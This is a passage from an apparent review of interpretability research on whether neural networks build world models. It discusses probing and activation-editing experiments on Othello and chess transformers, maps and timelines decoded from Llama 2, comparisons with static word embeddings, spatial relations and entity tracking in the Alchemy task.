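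When the drawing step could attend to the whole history, the gain vanished and the scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. This agrees with the theory, because the network could then use the earlier pictures after the viewpoint was given. In another version, the network received five fixed viewpoints at once, which made positions easier to decode but no easier to edit. These controls support the explanation well, but they don't include a network that must draw from a single step and is always given its viewpoint, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from the single-step limit alone.

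Causal states also describe only which differences a network has to keep, not the form in which it keeps them. In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, Brodjian and colleagues changed two discs at once, so that the new board was one that real games could produce, and scored only the moves whose legality changed. A good predictor must distinguish the two boards. The inverse map succeeded at +0.88, but the linear-probe and gradient edits still failed, at −0.04 and −0.94. The network keeps the difference, apparently in a form that the probe-based edits don't reach.

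### How long an edit lasts

All of these scores measure only the prediction immediately after an edit. In a transformer, the effect may not last beyond that prediction, because the network processes the original history again at the next step. On 32 Rayworld cases, the index for a successful edit fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step later. The effect lasted only when Brodjian and colleagues also rewrote the earlier pictures to show the disc on a path leading to its new place.

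*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the effect of an edit persists in three world models in the simulator sense, which generate future frames of a game or control task from their own earlier predictions. The researchers copied activations computed from the real next observation into the network for one step, then let it continue from its own predictions. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent without the edit. In all nine combinations of network and task, the copied activations improved the following eight predictions on average, but the benefit shrank over time in five.

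In DreamerV3, which has a recurrent memory, the edit's effect disappeared when Yao and colleagues restored that memory to its unedited value. In DIAMOND, which takes its own generated frames as input, restoring the newest frame removed most of the effect. Whether an edit lasts depends on where the network stores information between steps, so an edit that fades can still be good evidence about the step at which it was made. For a network like Othello-GPT, the stored information includes the list of moves.

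### A chess model's board and its estimate of the players

Chess has more kinds of piece than Othello and a huge supply of human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with eight and sixteen layers on 16 million Lichess games to predict one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. None of 100 sampled games it played matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

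A linear probe for each square classified it as empty or as one of twelve kinds of piece, labelled as the mover's or the opponent's. The probes were right for 99.6 per cent of squares in the larger network and 74.7 per cent in an untrained copy. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, 99.6 per cent accuracy per square would make only about 77 per cent of boards entirely correct.

Karvonen tested the network's internal board by deleting a piece from it. He chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece.

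| Larger network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece deleted from the activations | 85.4% | 92.0% |

An edit that only discouraged moves by that pawn would produce much of the rise from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. The fall in the other column is stronger evidence, because at least 6.6 per cent of the sampled moves were legal only on the edited board, such as a queen moving to the square that the pawn had left. Suppressing the pawn's moves would not explain those. However, the edit was imprecise and made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

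Human games also contain information about the players' skill, which chess measures with Elo ratings. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on the untrained network. To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a skill vector. Subtracting this vector cut the larger network's win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3 per cent.

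He then started games with 20 random moves, and the win rate fell to 16.7 per cent. Adding the skill vector raised it to 43.2 per cent. The skill probe had classified 99.4 per cent of such games as the work of weak players, so the network was probably imitating people who play badly. A drop in performance on unfamiliar positions can therefore come from the network's estimate of the players' skill as well as from an error about the board.

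### Chess from unfamiliar positions

Legality is a better test of a model's grasp of the rules than winning, since weak players follow the rules too. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and tested them against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary test games.

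One of these was a network trained on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next token. Against an opponent that moved at random, it made at least one illegal move in 10.7 per cent of games after familiar openings and 49.5 per cent after openings of 30 random moves by each player. Against an opponent that always chose the move most likely to provoke an error, the rates were under 40 per cent and 86.4 per cent. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move against this second opponent in 97.2 per cent of games, even after familiar openings.

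These failures could arise in tracking the board or in applying the rules to it. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) test only how a network applies the rules, by giving it the current position so that it does not need to track the board. They removed about 2.5 million positions of certain types from its training data, including all those with more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network still chose a legal move in 97.2 per cent of such positions. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, 99.36 per cent of its moves over whole games were legal. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, the rate was 90.2 per cent.

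Results also depend on how a position differs from familiar ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports tests of general language models on boards with randomly placed pieces. The player to move was in check in 54.0 per cent of these boards, compared with 0.4 per cent of familiar positions. Boards with a check accounted for 57 to 97 per cent of all illegal moves on the random boards, depending on the model, so much of the apparent general weakness on unfamiliar boards was difficulty with the rule that a player must get out of check.

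In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) test board tracking on its own. They trained several kinds of network on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, and counted a position as correct only if all 75 parts of it were right. On new human games, performance had mostly levelled off at about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, differences between designs persisted up to about 43 million, the largest size tested. At the two smallest sizes, recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move, did far better than transformers. The results show that human games are too easy a test of whether a network can track a board. They can't show that a network forms a representation of the board without being trained to, because these networks were trained to output it.

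Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting moves. In one test, the network played against an opponent that chose moves to make a board probe as wrong as possible. A network that relied on the decoded board should then have made many illegal moves, but the Lichess network made fewer than it did against random play. They also checked whether the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, which the Othello studies had not done. Only 19.3 per cent of the Lichess network's illegal moves under this attack would have been, so misread boards explain few of the errors.

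However, Balogh and Jelasity's probes use the activations after the last layer, where we would expect this result even from a network that depends on its internal board. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the middle of their Othello network worked, but edits near the end had no effect. Karvonen's chess results show the same pattern. When he deleted a piece in only the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 85.5 per cent of moves were legal on the new board. When he deleted it in only the eighth, 42.5 per cent were legal, barely above the 41.0 per cent without any edit. Balogh and Jelasity's attack and their check of illegal moves would be much more informative with a probe on the middle layers, where the internal board still affects the move.

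## Places and dates in the activations of language models

Board-game networks learn from games alone, so claims about large language models need evidence from networks trained on ordinary text. Geography and history are convenient subjects for such tests because places have known coordinates and many people have a known date of death. These facts are fixed, unlike the state of a game board, so a language model can store the location of Lagos, for example, in its weights during training and retrieve it whenever the name appears.

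Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* and tried to extract a map. They call what they found an ingredient of a world model, since a map of places doesn't show how anything changes.

### Six datasets and a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark ran names of places, people and works through language models and saved the residual stream at each name's last token, once for every layer. The activations for n names form a matrix A with n rows, and the true coordinates or dates form a second matrix Y. Their probe is a ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

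‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, because the probe has up to 8,192 weights for each coordinate and could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training names. The table gives the probe's R² on names left out of its training, using activations from 60 per cent of the way through two sizes of Llama 2.

| Dataset | Names | Target | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
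|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
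| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The historical figures died over a span of about 3,000 years, while the headlines cover only 2010 to 2020. New York was the hardest case, probably because most of its entries are obscure schools, churches and bridges.

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it also rose with model size. Llama 2 did far better than Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that training data explains the gap, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units never raised R² by more than 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly all the information about location that this larger probe could.

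### Changed prompts, held-out countries and single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark put different text in front of the names and measured how well a probe could still decode the location or date. A question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" made little difference, and neither did a hint that a place was in New York. Ten random tokens reduced accuracy considerably, and writing the names in capitals reduced it somewhat less. They collected new activations for each prompt and appear to have fitted a new probe to each set. If so, the result shows that the location stays decodable when the prompt changes, but not that a single probe works across prompts, which an invariance test requires.

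Their transfer tests address an objection they raise themselves. The model might have one feature for "in France", another for "in Kenya", and so on, with no information about where these countries are. A linear probe could still put each place at the centre of its country by giving the France feature a weight equal to the latitude of France, and doing the same for every other country. The map would then exist only in the probe.

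They therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years in the other datasets. In a separate experiment they left out whole types of entry, such as all the lakes or all the films. They measured proximity error, the share of entries that the probe puts closer to the true location than the entry in question. It is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing. These are the results for the 70B model:

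| Dataset | Region or period in training | Held out | Type of entry in training | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Places in the United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Places in New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
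| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for a held-out country is more than twice as large as usual but still far below 0.5. The probe puts such countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe has memorised the conversion to degrees. They concede that broader categories could produce the same pattern. For example, a probe never trained on Portugal could still put it in south-western Europe if the activations marked it as European, Atlantic and close to Spain in language.

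To find evidence that the model uses this information, they looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of the neurons they found respond to places according to location, and others respond to works or people according to date. They then fixed the activation of one such time neuron in Llama-2-7B at a series of values and gave the model prompts that ended "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer.

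They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change hurt prediction most. For one space neuron, all ten passages describe climate or temperature. For the other, most of the missing words were "Europe" or the name of a part of Europe. These lists show where each neuron matters most, but not how much it matters overall. The first neuron might encode climate and correlate with latitude only because climate does. The experiment with the time neuron is better evidence because the output changed in the expected way, but it covers only one neuron and three titles.

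### What a country label already predicts

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asks how much of this accuracy requires a map at all. One part of his answer is a calculation that involves no neural network. Take a predictor that knows only which country each place is in and always answers with the average coordinates of that country. The variance of latitude across all places splits into two parts:

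total variance = variance between country averages + variance within countries.

This predictor makes no error between countries, so all its error comes from the second part, and

R² = 1 − (variance within countries) / (total variance).

Six cities illustrate this. To the nearest degree, Oslo is at latitude 60 and Tromsø at 70, Rome at 42 and Milan at 45, and Nairobi at −1 and Mombasa at −4. The country averages are 65, 43.5 and −2.5. The squared differences from the overall average add up to about 4,815, and those from the country averages add up to 59. The predictor therefore scores 1 − 59/4,815, or about 0.99, although it gives Tromsø the same latitude as Oslo, which is about 1,100 kilometres further south.

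With average coordinates computed from the training places, this predictor has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on the real test places. Countries are small compared with the Earth, so little of the variance in coordinates is within countries. The effect is even stronger for dates. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the years of death in this dataset have a standard deviation of more than 400. The variance within centuries is therefore less than one per cent of the total, and a predictor given only the century has an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places.

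Unlike a list of countries, a map should show how places are ordered within a country, such as Tromsø being north of Oslo, and where countries lie relative to each other. The country predictor gets the relative positions of countries only from the coordinates in its training data. R² on a random sample of places around the world tests neither property well.

### Static word embeddings on the same names

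Barenholtz then reran the probes for world places and years of death with static word embeddings in place of the model's activations. He used the standard GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. This is crude, because the average for "Lake Victoria" combines what texts associate with "lake" and with "Victoria", including the queen and the Australian state. He therefore also used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits an article's vector to predict both the words around links to the article and the other articles it shares links with. Someone has to match each name to the right article, but no network processes the name after that.

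For comparison, he probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B himself, and his results for Llama 2 were within 0.01 of the published ones. The table covers the places and people that have an entity vector. "Order" is the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting the average for each country or century, so a predictor that uses only the country or century scores 0.

| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries | Median error, km | Year of death, R² | Order within centuries | Median error, years |
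|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

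Barenholtz reads this mostly as coarse sorting. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary, so word associations are well suited to putting names in the right group. The words that track longitude in GloVe are a good illustration. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western ones are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Llama 2 sorts better than the static vectors do, but most of its gain in R² still comes from choosing the right country or century. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. (This step also corrects every place that the probe had put in the wrong country, so it doesn't show that the order within countries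 was worthless.)

Llama 2 gives more precise locations than the entity vectors, with a median error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448, and it orders places within countries better. It does so even though it receives only a name, which may be ambiguous, while each entity vector already corresponds to a specific place. Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. The two measures can differ because R² is based on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many that are nearly right.

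Another of his experiments suggests the activations contain more fine detail than the table shows. He removed everything from them that a linear map could predict from country labels. The coordinates were then no longer decodable overall (R² of at most 0.01). But a new probe fitted to what was left ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama 2. This is likely because nearly all the variance lies between countries, so a probe fitted to raw coordinates mainly distinguishes countries. After he also removed what averaged GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

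This seems to be the best evidence in the comparison that Llama 2 encodes something finer than country membership. It is limited because the entity vectors might explain more of that order than GloVe does. There is almost no comparable evidence for dates. The correlation within centuries was 0.13 after he removed the century labels and 0.03 after he also removed the static part.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. He notes that Llama 2's advantage could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. He also says that a baseline for decoding can't test whether a network uses what a probe decodes, so it has no bearing on experiments that edit activations, such as those on Othello. Llama-2-7B was the largest model he tested, and larger ones may do better than coarse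 sorting.

### Why word statistics contain a rough map

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why static vectors contain coordinates in the first place. They assume that how often two places occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are, once one allows for how common each name is. If Pᵢ is the frequency of name i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur together, then

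Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. Word-embedding methods in effect compress a table of such normalised co-occurrences into a few hundred main components. When the entries depend only on distance, those components are waves across the map. In the simplest case, evenly spaced points on a loop, the vector for the point at position x is proportional to

(a₁ cos k₁x, a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₂ sin k₂x, …),

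where the k's are the frequencies of the waves. If C falls off exponentially, as it roughly does for dates, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes a. A linear probe can add waves together to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and so recover x itself. The approximation improves as the probe gets more components.

Karkada and colleagues tested this prediction on the 48 contiguous US states, computing the waves numerically because the states are unevenly spaced. The largest components of both word embeddings and language-model activations varied slowly across the map, much as predicted. The researchers also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from Wikipedia's statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season.

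The map and word-association explanations are therefore less opposed than they appear in the debate. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, word statistics contain graded information about location as well as country membership. The coarse part of the map hardly counts under the requirement that a world model be learned, since a linear function of simple word statistics already supplies it. The finer part might count, as would any sign that the network uses the map.

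### When a whole continent is missing

Barenholtz repeated the held-out test with larger regions. He left each of five continents out of the probe's training in turn, and did the same with five blocks of death years that each contained a fifth of the people. The table gives R² over all the held-out predictions.

| Representation | Continent held out (latitude / longitude) | Period held out |
|---|---|---|
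| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

Every representation does worse on an unseen continent than a constant guess at the average of that continent's coordinates. When Oceania was held out, Llama 2's median longitude error was 148 degrees, about the difference between Sydney and London. One possible reason is that Australian and British texts share a lot of vocabulary.

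Gurnee and Tegmark's result for countries was milder, which makes sense because a missing country still has neighbours in the training data. Without the Americas, hardly any training place has a longitude like New York's, so the probe has to extrapolate far outside the range it was fitted on. Its failure counts against a simple map in which two directions in the activations encode latitude and longitude and outweigh all other cues, but it does not rule out every kind of map. If the activations arranged places on a globe, for example, longitude would not be a weighted sum of the activations, and a linear probe could fit the training continents and still go badly wrong on a new one.

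The results for dates were somewhat better. Both language models scored above zero on unseen periods, while all the static vectors scored below zero, so the models may contain a weak timeline that these vectors lack. Llama 2's median error was about 100 to 130 years for the three middle periods, which have training data from both earlier and later periods. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest.

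Barenholtz's results on emotions also show that the value of a held-out test depends on what is held out. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicate which emotion a character in a story feels. To avoid merely detecting a word, they told the model that wrote the stories never to name the emotion or use a synonym. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 others, about twelve emotions, that a different model had written under the same instructions. On topics absent from training, averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right one of the twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Even a direction built only from the static vectors of the twelve emotion words reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Stories about grief share vocabulary whatever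 their topic and whether or not "grief" appears, so success on new topics is compatible with a purely lexical explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by adding emotion vectors to its activations, and static vectors can't be used to check that result.

### Editing a location

The direct way to find out whether a model uses its map is to move a city. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. As in the first Othello experiments, they changed the activations by small gradient steps until a probe gave the coordinates they wanted. (In these models nonlinear probes were clearly better than linear ones, unlike in Llama 2.)

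In one test, the researchers edited GPT-Neo's activations to move Tokyo toward Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, which they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea. The shift was too small to change the classifier's answer. The test shows that the edit affects the last layer in a sensible direction, but because it relies on a separate classifier, it doesn't show whether GPT-Neo itself would answer differently.

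Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Edits that moved cities closer to their true locations raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while edits in the opposite direction lowered it by about 50 points, nearly to zero. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best, and they conclude that it uses the spatial information. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an edit that only increases a probe's error has no target location, and after 80 steps it may have pushed the activations far from anything that a real city name produces. Random noise made no difference in the experiment with the classifier, but they describe no such comparison for sentence completion.

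Edits to numerical facts have had larger effects. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations that predict a model's own answer to questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" Seven directions were enough to predict birth years in Llama 2 13B with an R² of 0.91. They then shifted the activations by increasing amounts along one direction at a time. The model's answer for Popper changed from 1902, which is correct, to 1929, 1957 and 1968. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the model's answer was 0.84 for the birth years of 100 people, but only 0.55 for the longitude of places.

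These edits change the model's answers, but they are not very selective. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for targeted properties and 0.53 for untargeted ones. The gap was wider in the 13B model, but the average for untargeted properties was still 0.58. Some of the effect on untargeted properties is legitimate, since someone born later should usually die later too. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that part of it comes from directions that encode the size of numbers in general. One example that fits is Zittau, a German town whose stated population rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, about the population of the world.

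A convincing edit to a model's map would have to be as specific as the edit to D4 in Othello. If an experimenter moved Lyon to the coast of Portugal on that map, the model's answers about Lyon's country, nearest ocean and distance to Madrid should all change together, and its answer about Lyon's population should stay the same. Chen and colleagues scored only the country, and Heinzerling and Inui asked for one number at a time.

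### Objects above, below and behind each other

Models learn facts about cities during training, but in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions that a model can only get from its prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation in each description almost perfectly.

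They then compared the directions for different relations. In a low-dimensional subspace, "above" and "below" point in nearly opposite directions, and the direction for "above and left" is close to the sum of those for "above" and "left". For four such diagonal relations, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a two-dimensional version of the experiment and 0.91 in a three-dimensional one. In the full activation space, the averages were only 0.40 and 0.38. This geometry therefore describes a small part of the activations, which the researchers selected because it captures the differences between relations.

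Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the vectors for spatial relations by adding one to the activations just before the model answered where an object was. The answer matched the added relation in every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 per cent of cases for "right", 62 per cent for "in front" and 5 per cent for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain the failure of "behind", which is a single word.

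They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right direction word, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would score as well as one that changed where the model represents the cup. A question about the other object could distinguish these cases. If the edit has changed the represented position of the cup to above the table, the model should output that the table is below the cup. A vector that only promotes the word "above" would not produce that answer.

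### Longitude as a circle and the sky as a sphere

Longitude is circular, so a place at 179 degrees east is close to one at 179 degrees west, but a probe that predicts longitude as an ordinary number places them far apart. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) asked whether models encode this circularity. Their method needs only the single vector that an embedding model produces for a text. They computed an axis by subtracting the vectors of places at one end of a range from those at the other, then ranked all places by their position along it.

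They cut the globe into three arcs and compared the ranking with the true order of longitudes. The correlation was 0.79 from Manhattan east to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They were most interested in the last arc because it crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. They say the model may be capturing a circle.

The evidence for a circle is weak, because three straight axes that each order their own arc may not together form a loop. The Pacific arc is also the easiest to order. Most of its cities lie either in the far west of that ocean or in the Americas, so an axis that only separated those two groups would already produce a high correlation. The texts included country names ("Manhattan, United States"), which makes that separation even easier. A more direct test would fit one probe to (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is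 the longitude, using cities from everywhere except one arc, and then test it on that arc. Feuerstein and colleagues found a related limit with dates. Their time axis ordered news articles well between the dates that defined it but failed outside that range, which they attribute to gradual changes in news topics.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) fitted a closed surface, using 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They represented each object's true position as a point on a sphere, with three coordinates. Seven large models completed prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", and a linear probe predicted the coordinates from the eight largest components of the activations. They predicted each object's position with a probe fitted on all the others. In six of the seven models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the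 best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A flat star chart would have an edge where one coordinate jumps, and they found no trace of that coordinate in these components.

The sphere is better evidence of curved geometry than the three arcs, but constellations raise a problem similar to that of country labels. When Rigel is left out, the training data still include Betelgeuse and Orion itself, so a probe could do well by recognising the constellation. The sphere also depends on the prompt. It almost disappeared from the eight largest components when the prompts asked about an object's age, brightness or mythology, whereas in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments probes decoded place names about as well without a prompt as with one.

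Even a clean circle or sphere in a model's activations may play no part in its answers. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined the ring that the days of the week form in language models and found seven separate clusters with nothing between them. Moving the activations smoothly around the ring changed the model's behaviour in steps. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not edit their sphere to test whether the models use it. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the sky was much harder to decode from gpt-oss-120b than from the other models, yet gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70 per cent of the objects within one degree when asked directly for the coordinates of stars.

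## Keeping track of objects in a described situation

"The cup is above the table" describes a fixed arrangement, but in most stories and instructions objects change as the text goes on, and the text rarely lists their new states. A reader of "she poured the milk into the bowl" has to infer that the jug is now empty. Othello-GPT solves a similar problem when it tracks the discs on a board. Researchers have also looked for such tracking in models pretrained on ordinary text.

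### Seven beakers and a text adventure

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two small language models, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which turns the whole input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from those vectors. The researchers fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on two kinds of text.

The first, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The model predicts the next instruction. The second consists of transcripts from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. Here the model predicts the player's next action and the game's response.

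For a beaker, the linear probe averages the encoder's vectors over the words that first describe it, such as "the third beaker has 3 red". Call this average x. The same encoder also turns each possible statement about the beaker's contents c into a vector s_c, and the probe chooses the contents with the highest score:

score(c) = s_c · (Wx + b).

The probe therefore predicts the new contents from the model's representation of the words that state the old ones. In the adventure, a similar probe labels statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

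| Basis of the prediction | One beaker | All seven beakers | One object or pair in the adventure | Whole adventure state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
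| Most common final state, no language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement over the baselines comes from pretraining on ordinary text. Li, Nye and Andreas concluded that pretrained language models predict text at least partly by representing the changing state of entities, and that the models can learn to do so from text alone. They also cautioned that even the best probe recovered the complete state only about half the time, in tasks most people would find very simple.

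### Which beakers the probe gets right

Assuming that nothing changed is a strong baseline for beakers, because an instruction affects at most two of the seven. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, therefore looked at which beakers the probe had got right. In one of their examples, the first beaker has 1 unit of green, the second 2 of red and the third 3 of red. Someone pours the third into the first and mixes. The second beaker is unchanged, so its description still gives the answer. The pouring instruction alone shows that the third is empty. Only the first, which now holds 4 units of brown, requires combining the description with the instructions.

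The beaker was unchanged in 62.7 per cent of the cases and newly emptied in another 24.9 per cent. The probe was correct on 86.8 per cent of these easy cases but on only 3.1 per cent of the rest.

In the error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas, when the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it predicted either the beaker's original contents (36.8 per cent of errors) or "empty" (63.2 per cent). A probe that could only detect whether someone had emptied a beaker would make the same kinds of mistake. The evidence from linear probing is therefore much stronger for a representation of whether a beaker is empty than for one of what it contains.

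The encoder may still contain more information than the linear probe recovered. A BART decoder trained to write out the final state got all seven beakers right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe on BART and zero for the version with random weights. But a decoder is a powerful network and may work out the contents itself. Jin and Rinard faced the same ambiguity with their larger probe.

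*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that adding state descriptions to the training on Alchemy improved both language modelling and state prediction. This is another reason to doubt that ordinary training teaches a model to represent the full state, since a model that already tracked every beaker should have had little to gain from the descriptions.

### Making the model treat a beaker as empty

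Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the encoder's output. They used Alchemy texts that a program had written from templates, so they could check the continuations automatically. Two texts began with the same seven beakers, but one ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker completely and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, the researchers replaced the vectors at the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the other text. No input had produced this combination, in which both beakers should be empty. The decoder then wrote the next instruction, which should not pour, drain or mix either beaker.

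After the edit, 75.4 per cent of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent. Even without an edit, T5's continuations were consistent with the one beaker that a text had emptied only 93.0 or 87.2 per cent of the time, depending on the text. If errors about the two beakers were independent, a perfect edit to T5 would reach about 81 per cent, which is close to the 75.4 per cent observed.

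This is good evidence that the decoder uses what the encoder stores at a beaker's description. The evidence doesn't extend to the beaker's contents in general, because the edit tested only emptiness, which can be inferred from a single instruction. The replaced vectors might also mark the second beaker as the one mentioned in the last instruction, and the decoder might avoid it for that reason. Taking the replacement vectors from a text that drained only half the beaker would separate these explanations, since the model could then still pour from it. The paper notes that the experiment leaves open whether errors in the model's output come from errors in its representation of state.

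### Boxes whose contents change

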